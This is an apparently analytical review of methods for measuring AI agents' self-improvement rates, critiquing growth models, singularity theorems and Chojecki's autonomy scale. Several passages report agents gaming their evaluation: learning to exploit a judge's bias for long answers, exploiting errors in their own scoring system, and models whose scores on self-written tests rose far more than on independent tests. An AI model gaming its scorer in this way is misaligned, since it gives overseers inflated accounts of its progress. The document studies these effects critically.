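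In *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, Chojecki (2025) proposes a before-and-after test that is easy to repeat. The tester scores the agent, gives it a fixed budget (Chojecki suggests a billion tokens of self-play), scores it again when the budget runs out, and divides the gain by the budget. The result depends on the size of the budget. The example agent would get 0.20 per thousand dollars with a budget of $1,000, 0.175 with $2,000 and 0.147 with $3,000. Comparing two agents therefore requires the same budget for both, and a single pair of scores can't reveal any curvature.

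Chojecki reports no measurements of real agents for any of his methods. In the paper that introduced κ, he gives values of 0.007 for a "self-improving" agent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.004 to 0.010, and 0.012 for an "orchestrator" that directs other agents. He states that these numbers are synthetic and only illustrate what a report could look like. They are also inconsistent with his formulas. One simulated agent has a self-revision score of 0 and a composite index of 0.40, but the index is a geometric mean, so a score of 0 should make it 0.

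### Crediting a gain to the agent

An agent's score can rise through selection alone, even if the agent hasn't improved. Suppose an agent tests 99 edits to itself on the same problems, keeps each one that beats the best score so far, and none of the edits has any effect. Chen and colleagues calculate that it will accept 4.2 edits on average, and that its score will rise by about 2.5 times the standard error of a single test. For an agent that solves half of 100 problems, this is a gain of about 0.125. The calculation assumes that the errors in the edits' scores are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, the agent would accept no edits.

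Testing the final agent on problems not used to choose edits removes this illusion on average. Chen and colleagues found that 54 of the 90 studies (60 per cent) did this. An AI assistant did much of their classification, and the share was 45 per cent in a random sample that people checked.

Testing the agent on new problems doesn't remove the error in measured gain if the grader shares the biases of the judge inside the loop. If the judge favours long answers, the agent learns to write them, and a similar grader will also score them too highly. The measured gain then exceeds the real gain by the increase in how much the judge overrates the agent, multiplied by the fraction of that overrating the grader shares.

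The test environment can also get easier or harder by itself, which is the reason for Chojecki's frozen control. Subtracting the control's change from the agent's is called difference-in-differences, and in his search-index example it gives

(0.84 − 0.78) − (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.04

If the index cost $500 to build, the rate is 0.08 per thousand dollars, not the 0.12 calculated from the agent's own scores. The method assumes that the change in the environment would have affected both copies equally.

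People may have contributed to the remaining gain of 0.04. For his self-revision axis, Chojecki multiplies each gain by the agent's share of the work of proposing, implementing and validating the change. If the agent's share is 0.9, it gets credit for a gain of 0.036. The formula for κ has no such factor, so an agent whose engineers wrote every improvement can have the same κ as one that made every improvement itself.

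A frozen control shows that something in the update helped, but not which part. To find out, the tester removes one change and checks whether the gain disappears. Chojecki requires the score to return to roughly its level before the update, which is 0.78 in his example. That target is slightly too low, because the environment had become easier. Without its new index, the agent should score about 0.80, like the frozen copy. Chojecki also requires the difference-in-differences for this agent to be close to zero, which does account for the easier environment.

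Removal tests can mislead when changes overlap. If an agent adds two tools that fix the same errors, removing either one leaves its score at 0.84, so both look useless, but removing both would lower the score to 0.80. Changes to a model's weights are harder to test because they usually can't be removed separately. The tester can go back to an earlier version, but that removes everything the model has learned since.

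Finally, the agent might have done as well by using the same resources for more attempts, with no lasting change to itself. Most of the 90 studies compared their system with an alternative, but Chen and colleagues found only 33 that gave the alternative an equal budget.

### Testing whether the agent improves itself better

An agent can pass all of these checks without becoming better at self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates the learner, which does the tasks, from the improver, which decides how the learner changes. A robot that practises on its failed grasps improves its learner. If it also detects that it has too little experience of objects slipping, and changes how it collects practice data from then on, it has revised its improver. The revision might make later learning faster, slower or no different.

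Even a perfectly measured curve C(R) can't show whether a change in gains comes from the learner or the improver, because the two change together. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a system that both score zero. Any improver, good or bad, would add 0.1 to version A and 0.8 to version B. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one appears eight times better, even though the two would do equally well on the same version. Rising gains may therefore come from an unchanged improver that has reached easier problems, and falling gains from a better improver working near the maximum score.

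The solution is a swap test, in which the tester gives the old and new improvers identical copies of the same learner and the same budget, then compares the results. Chen and colleagues describe one such test, in which the MetaRSI system added 7.2 points with its updated improver and 4.9 with its original one. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four ran a swap test with equal budgets. The later improver did better in three of them, and the fourth had mixed results.

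A more common experiment compares an agent that can revise its improver throughout a run with one whose improver stays fixed. This shows whether allowing revisions improves results over the whole run. But the two agents soon have different learners, so the comparison doesn't show that the later improver would do better than the earlier one from the same starting point. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds a narrower control that keeps the improver but withholds the repair knowledge it has acquired, to test how much that knowledge contributed.

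*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) includes the cost of finding and testing a better improver in the improvement budget. If the new improver saves $50 per round and cost $1,000 to find and test, it takes 20 rounds to break even.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) measures the same ability by the work an improvement takes instead of the points gained. An agent shows "recursive gain" if it helped produce its successor, and the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. What counts as "comparable" again depends on the scale. The example agent's first gain of 0.20 cost $1,000 and, assuming steady progress between checkpoints, its next 0.20 cost about $1,560, so improvement got harder. In log-odds, its first gain of 0.85 cost $1,000 and its next 0.85 cost about $950, so improvement got slightly easier.

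## What happens to the rate as resources accumulate

Every dollar that a continually improving agent spends on itself raises its capability, but the gain per dollar may shrink, hold steady or grow as total spending increases. The gain must eventually shrink if capability is measured by a score capped at 1. On a scale with no upper limit, the outcome depends on how the slope of the curve of capability against spending changes as capability rises.

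### Running out of room

To reach the higher levels of Chojecki's autonomy scale, an agent has to keep its absolute rate of gain, κ, at or above a floor, κ*, that the tester publishes in advance. Holding that floor while spending R raises the score by at least κ*R. An agent that starts at C₀ can gain at most 1 − C₀, so it can hold the floor only while

R ≤ (1 − C₀)/κ*

If an agent must gain at least 0.05 per thousand dollars, an agent at 0.50 can meet the requirement for at most another $10,000 of spending. An agent at 0.94 can meet it for at most another $1,200, because it has less left to gain.

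The average rate since the start can't exceed (1 − C₀)/R, so it tends to zero as R grows. After a million dollars of spending, the agent that began at 0.50 has gained at most 0.0005 per thousand dollars on average.

κ itself doesn't have to settle at zero, because it can spike. Suppose an agent improves only in bursts, one after each thousand dollars of spending, and κ is 0.10 per thousand dollars during a burst. If the first burst lasts for $500 of spending, the next for $250, the next for $125 and so on, κ returns to 0.10 forever, yet the bursts add up to a total gain of only 0.10. Spikes are impossible if κ never rises. In that case every earlier rate was at least as high as the current one, so κ itself can't exceed (1 − C₀)/R.

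Bobadilla-Suarez proves a version of this for rounds of revision, with the algebra checked in the proof assistant Lean. If every round raises the expected quality score, the gains sum to at most the initial gap, so they shrink towards zero. If some rounds lower the score, the gains need not shrink, because an agent can lose 0.05 in one round, regain it in the next, and repeat this forever. Chojecki's self-revision axis counts gains and ignores losses, so it would credit this agent with every 0.05 it regains.

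*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the share of all tasks that a system can solve as its capacity grows, assuming that each larger system solves everything the smaller one did. The share has to level off even if the system keeps learning new tasks. If one task carries half the total weight, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, an agent that masters one task per thousand dollars, in that order, can keep learning indefinitely, but each new task adds half as much to the share as the one before.

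### The test's ceiling and the agent's

A score can flatten because the battery has few problems left that the agent fails, or because the agent has run out of ways to improve. A harder battery can help distinguish the two. If an agent rises only from 0.97 to 0.98 on the old battery but from 0.30 to 0.45 on a harder one, the old battery was limiting the score. Hebbar and colleagues' legal agent had instead run out of ways to improve through scaffold edits, since weight training raised its score on the same test after those edits had stalled.

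Bobadilla-Suarez suggests that a model with frozen weights has an ultimate ceiling that no scaffold can raise. Rewriting the scaffold could still put new improvements within reach, so gains might speed up for a while before they fade. He labels both the ceiling and the scaffold's ability to extend the agent's reach as assumptions. He proposes testing the second by holding the model fixed and adding scaffold capabilities one at a time, but hasn't run the experiment.

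His data show how hard it is to find the cause of a plateau. He gave agents four rounds to fix each of 55 software issues, and the gain per round shrank towards zero, but the remaining issues were also fewer and harder. In 401 real development sessions with AI, the amount of code changed fell from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next. It fell in the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools, so the decline may be a feature of software projects and only weak evidence about the limits of AI.

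Different limits could cap an agent's capability at very different levels. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several, including gaps in the training data, the best performance a neural network can achieve with a given amount of computing, the best possible silicon chip, and the limits of any reasoner at all. An agent could stop improving because of gaps in its training data while still far below the limits of any reasoner.

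A test with infinitely many tasks can still have a top score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) uses the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real agents can only approach it. Because the score has a maximum, its long-run average rate of gain must also tend to zero, however many new tasks the agent meets.

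### Three regimes on an unbounded scale

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" as different claims. The second makes sense only on a scale with no top, such as Burtsev's cost coordinate or METR's time horizon. The simplest model on such a scale makes the slope a power of capability:

dC/dR = aC^φ

Here a is the slope when C is 1, and φ is an elasticity: when C rises by one per cent, the slope changes by about φ per cent. Many growth models of whole research sectors use the same form. Separating the variables and integrating gives

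C(R) = [C₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)aR]^(1/(1−φ)) if φ is not 1

C(R) = C₀e^(aR) if φ = 1

With a = 0.1 and C₀ = 1, three values of φ give these levels of capability:

| R | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |

The absolute rate is aC^φ, and dividing it by C gives the relative rate, aC^(φ−1). As spending accumulates, they behave as follows:

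| φ | Absolute rate | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |
| 0 | Constant | Falls to zero |
| Between 0 and 1 | Rises without limit | Falls to zero |
| 1 | Rises without limit | Constant |
| Above 1 | Infinite at a finite R | Infinite at a finite R |

When φ is 0.5, for example, the absolute rate rises from 0.10 to 0.15 over the first ten units of spending, while the relative rate falls from 10 per cent to 6.7 per cent. Capability has no upper limit in any row of the table, even where both rates fall towards zero. With φ = −1, the agent's capability reaches only 14.2 after 1,000 units, when κ is down to 0.007, but it will still pass any given level with enough spending.

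When φ is above 1, capability becomes infinite once spending reaches

R = C₀^(1−φ)/(a(φ − 1))

The model reaches infinity after 10 units of time for φ = 2, 100 for φ = 1.1 and 1,000 for φ = 1.01, but never for φ = 0.99. An error of only a few hundredths in an estimate of φ could therefore leave it unclear whether the model predicts infinity.

A ceiling is also hard to detect from early data. If the φ = 1 agent had a ceiling of 1,000 and its relative rate fell in proportion to the room left, its capability would follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve. It would be 2.71 instead of 2.72 at R = 10, but 957 instead of about 22,000 at R = 100.

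### Reaching infinity

In the power-law model, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity on a finite budget. Ord shows that this is a quirk of power laws. He writes his equations with time in place of resources, but the mathematics is the same. If the slope is any positive function f(C), going from C to C + dC takes dC/f(C) units, so reaching infinity takes

∫ dC/f(C), from C₀ to infinity

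Suppose an agent with capability C gains f(C) per unit of resources. The resources it needs to reach infinite capability equal the integral of 1/f(C) from its starting capability to infinity. If this integral is finite, capability diverges after a finite amount of resources. If f(C) = C ln C, the integral is infinite, so capability stays finite for any finite amount of resources. Growth is still very fast. An agent that starts at 2 reaches 6.6 after one unit of resources, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

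A rising relative growth rate is weak evidence that capability will become infinite in finite time. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If that pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

Capability that becomes infinite at a finite amount of resources also need not do so in a finite time. The φ = 2 agent's capability becomes infinite at 10 units, which takes ten days if it uses one unit a day. If its resource use tapers off so that the total never reaches 10, its capability stays finite forever. The φ = 1 agent's capability is finite at every R, so it can become infinite by a given date only if the agent's total resource use also becomes infinite by then.

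Real self-improvement happens in rounds, which makes divergence harder. Suppose the φ = 2 agent spends one unit per round and can use its new capability only in the next round. After ten rounds its capability is 6.1 rather than infinite. It stays finite in every later round, but it exceeds 16,000 after the fifteenth, so staying finite isn't much of a limit in practice.

Ord proves that growth in rounds diverges in finite time if and only if the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. Rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on take 4 years in total. Rounds of 1 year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on shrink too slowly, so their total length is infinite and growth cannot diverge in finite time, however large the gain per round. Likewise, if every round uses at least some minimum amount of a resource, a finite supply allows only finitely many rounds.

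Ord thinks there is probably a minimum time for each round of self-improvement. An agent might redesign its scaffold in seconds, but designing better pretraining takes months and a new chip-making technology takes decades. Once rounds stop getting shorter, capability grows exponentially if the agent gains a fixed percentage per round, and linearly if it gains a fixed amount.

Some infinities arise only from the scale used to measure capability. Suppose C is the average number of tasks an agent attempts for each one it fails, so its failure rate is 1/C. In the φ = 2 example, C = 1/(1 − 0.1R), so the success rate is 0.1R. It rises by a constant 0.1 per unit of R, from 0 at R = 0 to 1 at R = 10, where "infinite capability" means a perfect score on the battery. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that disappears when one measures differently. He notes that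 METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like C. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on METR's kind of task, but the agent could still lack other skills.

Changing the scale doesn't always remove an infinity. For example, if C goes to infinity at R = 10, so does its logarithm. Ord's test for divergence gives the same answer on any two scales that grow without limit together, but the sign of the curvature can differ.

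For human population, this kind of extrapolation gave dates that were of little use as forecasts. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that population and economic output had grown along a curve that reaches infinity around 2052, give or take ten years. But the population growth rate had already peaked in 1970. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits a similar curve to population up to 1700, and that curve reaches infinity in 3130. It gives a population of 0.8 billion for today, a tenth of the real figure, because growth sped up after 1700.

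### Steady progress at a vanishing rate

A rate that falls to zero per dollar can coexist with steady progress per year. Suppose capability rises by about 10 points each time cumulative spending grows tenfold:

C = 10 log₁₀(1 + R)

The slope of this curve is 4.34/(1 + R), which tends to zero. Now suppose that yearly spending also grows tenfold every year.

| Year | Spending in the year | Gain in the year | Gain per unit spent |
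|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.8 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 100 | 9.7 | 0.097 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.010 |

The gain per year settles at 10 points while the gain per unit falls almost tenfold each year. If spending then stayed at 1,000 a year, the gain would drop to 2.8 points in the fifth year and 1.7 in the sixth.

Genewein and colleagues consider a similar possibility for AI as a whole. They estimate that effective compute, which is computing adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. To get this figure, they multiply the annual growth in computing per dollar (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times), then round down from 11.25. Capability would rise linearly over time if it depends on the logarithm of effective compute, and exponentially if it is proportional to effective compute. They consider both possible, along with anything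 in between.

Effective compute would be a misleading unit for R, though, because it counts better algorithms as a resource, and a self-improving agent produces some of those algorithms itself. The agent's own improvements would therefore lower its measured gain per unit of resource. In the straight-line case, the gain per unit of effective compute would fall tenfold a year, but the gain per dollar would fall only 2.5-fold.

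### Conditions for a singularity

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn these ideas into tests that a laboratory or regulator could run. They define a singularity as a finite date at which either capability goes to infinity, or capability approaches a finite level while its speed of growth goes to infinity. The second kind could happen even on a bounded score. For example, 1 − √(1 − t) reaches 1 at t = 1, where its slope is infinite. Their main theorems deal with the first kind.

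Under the theorem that predicts a singularity, capability becomes infinite no later than time C₀^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)) if its growth per unit of time is always at least aC^p, with p above 1. This is the same formula as for the φ = 2 agent, but with time in place of resources. Jafari and colleagues also cover growth that meets this condition only above some threshold, but that version has two mistakes. It relies on an unstated assumption that the agent reaches the threshold, and its formula gives impossible dates. With a = 0.1, p = 2, a starting level of 1 and a threshold of 2, the latest date it gives is five units of time before the start.

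The theorems that rule out a singularity use an upper limit on growth:

dC/dt ≤ Φ(C) · s(t)

Here s(t) is the rate at which the agent's hardware can do useful work, and Φ(C) describes how much more a given amount of work achieves as capability rises. Capability stays finite at every date if s(t) has a finite total over any finite period and the integral of 1/Φ(C) diverges as C goes to infinity. The second requirement, called the Osgood condition, uses the same integral as Ord's test. It holds if Φ grows at most linearly with C.

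#### Physical and resource limits

Jafari and colleagues derive their limit on s(t) from power, memory bandwidth or the speed at which data enter and leave the machine, whichever is tightest. The power limit comes from Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 27°C. A data centre that devoted a gigawatt to erasing bits could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ per second. Real facilities would erase fewer, since some power goes to cooling and some is lost in conversion.

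The model converts bits to capability by multiplying the number of bits erased by the largest capability gain that one erased bit can produce. It treats this gain as a constant, whose value is neither measured nor derived. Physics limits how many bits a data centre can process, but it doesn't limit how much an agent can learn from each bit.

Even with that constant, a power limit doesn't rule out a singularity. If s(t) stays at 0.1 and Φ(C) = C², an agent whose capability starts at 1 could still reach infinite capability at t = 10, because each unit of work adds more capability than the last. Ruling out a singularity depends crucially on the Osgood condition, which is an assumption about how AI improves.

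Resources can also grow as capability grows. To account for this, Jafari and colleagues add up the elasticities for the direct effect of capability on its own growth, the effect of better algorithms, and the effects of extra compute, data and energy. A total above 1 allows a singularity. Limits on supply keep some of these elasticities low. If capital grows by 50 per cent a year and the power supply by 10 per cent, power rises by only about 0.2 per cent for each one per cent rise in capital. But the elasticity in the sum is the rise in power for each one per cent rise in capability. The two figures are equal only if capital and capability grow at the same percentage rate, which Jafari and colleagues don't establish.

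| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Growth of at least aC^p, with p above 1, leads to infinity in finite time | Theorem |
| AI capability grows this way | Assumption |
| Limited hardware and the Osgood condition together prevent infinity | Theorem |
| AI capability satisfies the Osgood condition | Assumption |
| Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy | Physical law |
| One bit can add only a fixed maximum of capability | Assumption |

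#### From theorem to test

The standard measure of capability that Jafari and colleagues propose is a poor match for their theorems. It rises as an agent's errors fall towards an irreducible minimum on each task. If that minimum is truly irreducible, the measure has a ceiling, so capability can't become infinite. For example, an agent whose error starts at twice the minimum on every task can gain at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The ceiling disappears only if the stated minimums are cautious estimates that an agent can beat.

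The paper's main statistical test estimates p, the percentage change in the speed of growth for each one per cent rise in capability. The value of p depends on where the capability scale puts zero. An agent growing exponentially has a p of 1. Adding 10 to all its scores doesn't change the agent, but it raises p to 2 at the point where the original score is 10, and a p of 2 looks like runaway growth. The paper treats scales that differ by an added constant as equivalent.

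The test is also biased towards reassurance. Its default hypothesis is that p is at most 1, and if the data don't reject this and the estimated Φ satisfies the Osgood condition, Jafari and colleagues consider the absence of a singularity certified. But noisy data rarely reject a hypothesis, so a laboratory with poor measurements would pass more easily. The Osgood condition also concerns Φ at every level up to infinity, including levels no agent has reached. Ord points out more generally that returns over a finite period can't settle whether growth will diverge.

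One case study by Jafari and colleagues reaches the wrong conclusion even under its own assumptions. Capital grows so fast that it becomes infinite at a finite date, and so does compute. They conclude that capability nevertheless stays finite if p is at most 1, but they also state that the resources' cumulative contribution to growth is infinite by that date. If so, the capability of an agent with p = 1 also becomes infinite by then, just as the φ = 1 agent's would if its spending became infinite. The contribution is infinite only if capability responds strongly enough to capital, a condition the paper omits. The case also conflicts with the paper's own investment model, in which borrowing limits and diminishing profits keep capital from growing faster than exponentially.

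## Does a sustained positive rate lead to superintelligence?

If an agent's score cannot exceed 1, its gains must eventually shrink, but the agent could overtake every human expert first. Chojecki offers a proof that an agent already improving fast enough will do so after using a finite amount of resources.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gave an earlier, philosophical version of this idea by turning Good's reasoning into three premises: there will be human-level AI; soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chojecki replaces intelligence with test scores and "soon afterwards" with amounts of spending, which makes the argument much easier to check.

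### The levels

Chojecki's Autonomous AI (AAI) scale runs from AAI-0 (fixed automation) to AAI-5 (superintelligence). The rate of gain, κ, matters from AAI-2 upwards, and AAI-3 and AAI-4 require it to reach the tester's minimum, κ*.

| Level | Requirement on the rate | Some other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AAI-2, "self-improving AI" | κ above 0 for seven days in a row in at least one domain | Keeps 80% of its composite index for a week while the software around it changes, without human repairs |
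| AAI-3, "baby AGI" (artificial general intelligence) | κ at or above κ* in several domains | Finds and installs a new kind of tool, with a gain that disappears when the tool is removed |
| AAI-4, "full AGI" | κ stays at or above κ* across domains | Matches human professionals in every task family at a competitive cost |
| AAI-5, superintelligence | Log-odds rate not falling in at least 80% of families, and falling only slowly in the rest | Beats teams of experts in every family by a statistically significant margin |

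Each level also sets minimum scores on the ten axes. A software agent that only just meets these minimums has a composite index of about 0.60 at AAI-3 and about 0.80 at AAI-4. For AAI-5, the index must also rise two steps above its AAI-4 value, and each step multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. If the factor is 3, an agent that reached AAI-4 at 0.80 must reach 0.973.

### The theorem and its proof

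Theorem 3.1 of Chojecki's paper states that an agent certified at AAI-3 reaches AAI-4 and then AAI-5 after finite spending. It first squeezes κ onto a scale from 0 to 1, for instance with

κ̄ = κ/(κ + κ½)

where κ½ is the rate that counts as 0.5. Suppose the agent gets its AAI-3 certificate when its cumulative resources are R₀. The theorem then makes six assumptions.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
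|---|---|---|
| Rate escape | dκ̄/dR ≥ a(1 − κ̄)^β for all R ≥ R₀, with a > 0 and 0 < β < 1 | The rate of gain keeps rising |
| Spending floor | dR/dt ≥ r_min > 0 | Spending never slows to a trickle |
| Responsive axes | dx/dR ≥ ρₓ > 0 while axis x is below its threshold | Every axis score rises steadily until it is high enough |
| Growing margins | dmᵢ/dR ≥ μᵢ > 0 while mᵢ is below ζ | In every task family i, the agent's margin over experts, mᵢ, grows until it passes the superhuman threshold, ζ |
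| Lasting closures | None given | The agent keeps passing the tests of maintaining itself and adding tools |
| Innovation | A rate above 0 | The agent keeps adding useful tools and revising itself successfully |

The proof has two steps. The first integrates the rate-escape inequality, which shows that κ̄ climbs from its starting value κ̄₀ to any level 1 − ε after at most

[(1 − κ̄₀)^(1−β) − ε^(1−β)]/(a(1 − β))

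units of resources. From then on κ has a positive floor, so the log-odds of the score rise at least in proportion to spending, as long as the score stays clear of 1. Any fixed gap in the score therefore closes after finite spending.

The second step covers the axes and margins. An axis that starts at x₀ needs at most (θₓ − x₀)/ρₓ units to reach its threshold θₓ. For example, if planning has to go from 0.70 to 0.90 and gains at least 0.01 per unit, it takes at most 20 units. The axis that needs the most units determines the total, and the same calculation works for the margins. The closures and innovation continue by assumption, so Chojecki concludes that the agent passes the remaining gates. Because spending has a floor, the agent uses this finite amount of resources in a finite time.

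### The assumptions contradict each other

The right-hand side of the rate-escape inequality is positive, so κ̄ can only rise. This means κ also rises and never drops below its starting value, κ₀. Because the score is capped at 1, this can continue for at most (1 − C₀)/κ₀ units, which is 40 for an agent that starts at 0.60 and gains 0.01 per unit. No agent can satisfy rate escape for all later R, so the theorem as written applies to no agent.

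The score passes 1 sooner than this because rate escape also makes the agent speed up. With κ½ = 0.01, a = 0.02 and β = 0.5, it does so after about 21 units, even if κ̄ rises no faster than the inequality requires.

Rate escape would be a problem even without a maximum score. With the same numbers, κ̄ reaches 1 after 71 units, although its definition keeps it below 1. A κ̄ of 1 would mean an infinite κ, so on an unbounded scale the assumption amounts to an explosion after a finite number of units, which is close to what the theorem is meant to prove. Chojecki could have avoided this problem, though not the conflict with the maximum score, by letting β be 1 or more. The proof would still work, because it only needs κ̄ to get near 1.

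### Two repairs

The assumptions about axes and margins stop applying once the agent passes the relevant threshold. The natural fix is to require rate escape likewise only until the agent has passed every AAI-5 gate.

This removes the contradiction. In the example, the score passes 0.80 after 13.6 units and 0.973 after 20.5 units, when κ̄ is 0.75, so both quantities are still below 1. If each axis closes the same fraction of its gap to 1 as spending grows, every axis is above 0.95 by the time the index reaches 0.973. After that, the rate can fall and the score can level off.

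The rate has to fall very abruptly, though. At 0.973 the agent is gaining 0.030 per unit, three times its starting rate, and at that rate it would reach 1 in less than one more unit. The repaired theorem therefore describes an agent that improves fastest just before it has no room left to improve. That is possible, but it would be strange if the agent's last remaining failures are its hardest.

The repair also makes the acceleration unnecessary, because κ only has to stay at or above a positive constant for long enough. If κ stays at 0.01, for example, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.973 in 37.3 units.

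Chojecki supplies a weaker condition himself, which he calls "escape velocity". It requires the log-odds rate to stay at or above some positive constant v, and it guarantees that the agent reaches a target score C₁ within

[ln(C₁/(1 − C₁)) − ln(C₀/(1 − C₀))]/v

units. At a score of 0.60, a κ of 0.01 is a log-odds rate of about 0.042, and holding that rate takes the agent to 0.973 in 76 units. Unlike rate escape, this condition can hold forever, because log-odds have no maximum and the score approaches 1 without reaching it.

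But κ falls as the score rises, to 0.0067 at a score of 0.80 and 0.0011 at 0.973. If κ* is 0.007, the agent could have AAI-4 scores and still fail the AAI-4 gate on κ. So this repair makes the claim about scores hold but doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches the AAI levels.

The proof omits three gates under either repair. AAI-4 requires κ to stay at or above κ* across domains, and AAI-5 requires that the log-odds rate isn't falling in most families. Rate escape covers only the composite index, which could rise quickly while some families stall. AAI-5 also requires an innovation score of at least 0.8, calculated from how often the agent adds useful tools and revises itself successfully. The theorem assumes only that these additions and revisions happen at some rate above zero. If each monthly addition or revision adds 0.05 to the score, an agent that makes two a month scores 0.1.

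Someone could fix these gaps by adding three more assumptions, but the theorem would then assume even more of its conclusion.

### How much the premises assume

Even in the repaired version, the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions about axes and margins. If every axis rises at a guaranteed minimum rate until it passes its gate, then every axis passes its gate. The proof doesn't address the hard question of whether real agents behave like this.

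There are good reasons to doubt that agents satisfy this assumption. It applies to all the axes at once, while R is the agent's total spending. Under the assumption, an agent that spends its next thousand dollars entirely on planning must also get better at memory, tool use and coordination, unless those axes have already passed their thresholds. An agent that gets better at coding but worse at answering customers also violates the assumption if the loss lowers an axis that is still below its threshold.

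The assumption about margins is at least as demanding. Chojecki cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as a case of rapid self-improvement. It became superhuman at Go, so a positive rate can lead that far in one domain where results are judged perfectly. But AAI-5 requires a lead over experts in every family, and more games of Go would not have given the program any lead in repairing software.

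If a team of experts scores 1 on every task in a family, an agent can at best match the team on that family. If even one family is like this, no agent can reach AAI-5, however capable it is.

In other families the bar may be very low. Chojecki measures the margin in standard errors and suggests 2 as the threshold. Suppose an agent scores 0.01 higher than the experts on average, and the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.2. The margin is 0.5 on a family of 100 tasks and 2 on a family of 1,600, so the agent becomes "superhuman" because the tester used more tasks. AAI-5 establishes that an agent is reliably better than experts, but perhaps only slightly, whereas Chalmers's comparison with a mouse describes a far larger gap.

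Chalmers defined defeaters as things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, unwillingness or active prevention. He avoided defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because the conclusion would then be nearly trivial. Chojecki's premises come close to using that broader definition, since they exclude anything that could stop an axis or a margin from reaching its gate.

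Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the wider claim that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this claim rests on scientifically implausible growth assumptions, and that Chalmers and Bostrom don't overcome the case for scepticism. Rate escape is a particularly strong growth assumption, but Chojecki does state it explicitly, and a tester could check on real agents whether κ rises with spending and whether every axis and margin also rises.

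His next paper on the subject, dated two weeks later, gives a reason to expect the opposite. An agent that trains against its own scoring system may learn to exploit that system's mistakes. Chojecki models this as a steady loss of agreement between the internal score and the real one, after which his theory no longer guarantees even a positive κ. He recommends periodically strengthening the scoring system, for instance with new human data. An agent that needs such strengthening can't rely on rate escape to continue by itself.

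### What a positive rate does support

In later papers Chojecki sometimes drops the floor κ* and requires only that κ stay positive. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* uses "ignition" for a positive κ sustained across families. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* describes AAI-4 as sustained, autonomous improvement with κ above zero and likens it to "superintelligent" performance.

A sustained positive rate is a much weaker condition. It doesn't lead to superintelligence, or to any particular score above the current one, unless something keeps the rate from shrinking too fast. Suppose an agent starts at 0.60 with a κ of 0.01, and κ halves with every ten units of spending. The rate stays positive forever, but the gains add up to only 0.144, so the agent never reaches 0.75, let alone the 0.80 of a minimal AAI-4 agent.

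A positive κ means that the agent's score is rising. It does not show that the agent caused the rise, that the rise will continue, or that the agent is getting better at improving itself.

In *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks*, Chojecki takes a positive κ to mean that the score is rising on one battery of tests at one level of spending, which is about right. κ can also depend on who writes the tests. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), language models built AI agents, wrote tests for them and then tried to raise their scores. Across 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, scores on the model's own tests rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, while scores on separate tests rose by 3.2. A κ based on the model's own tests would have been about five times too high. The direction of change was more trustworthy than its size. When both scores changed, they moved the same way 10 times out of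 11. But in 6 of the 24 rounds of changes, the score on the model's own tests rose while the score on the separate tests stayed the same.

A positive κ doesn't show that the agent caused the rise in measured capability. Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as a lasting change that an agent makes to itself using signals from its own activity, such as test results or critiques. An engineer's patch or an easier test environment could also produce a positive κ, so Chojecki requires frozen controls and removal tests as well for parts of his scale.

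A positive rate of gain doesn't show that the rise will continue, because a slope describes the curve only where the agent is now. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives an example of how a large gain can leave the maximum capability unchanged. Two search procedures repaired small logic programs by changing up to seven operators, with 2,187 possible targets. One tried candidates in a fixed order and needed 1,094 checks on average. The other used the same order but skipped any candidate that earlier failures had ruled out, and it needed about 10 checks on average and never more than 35.

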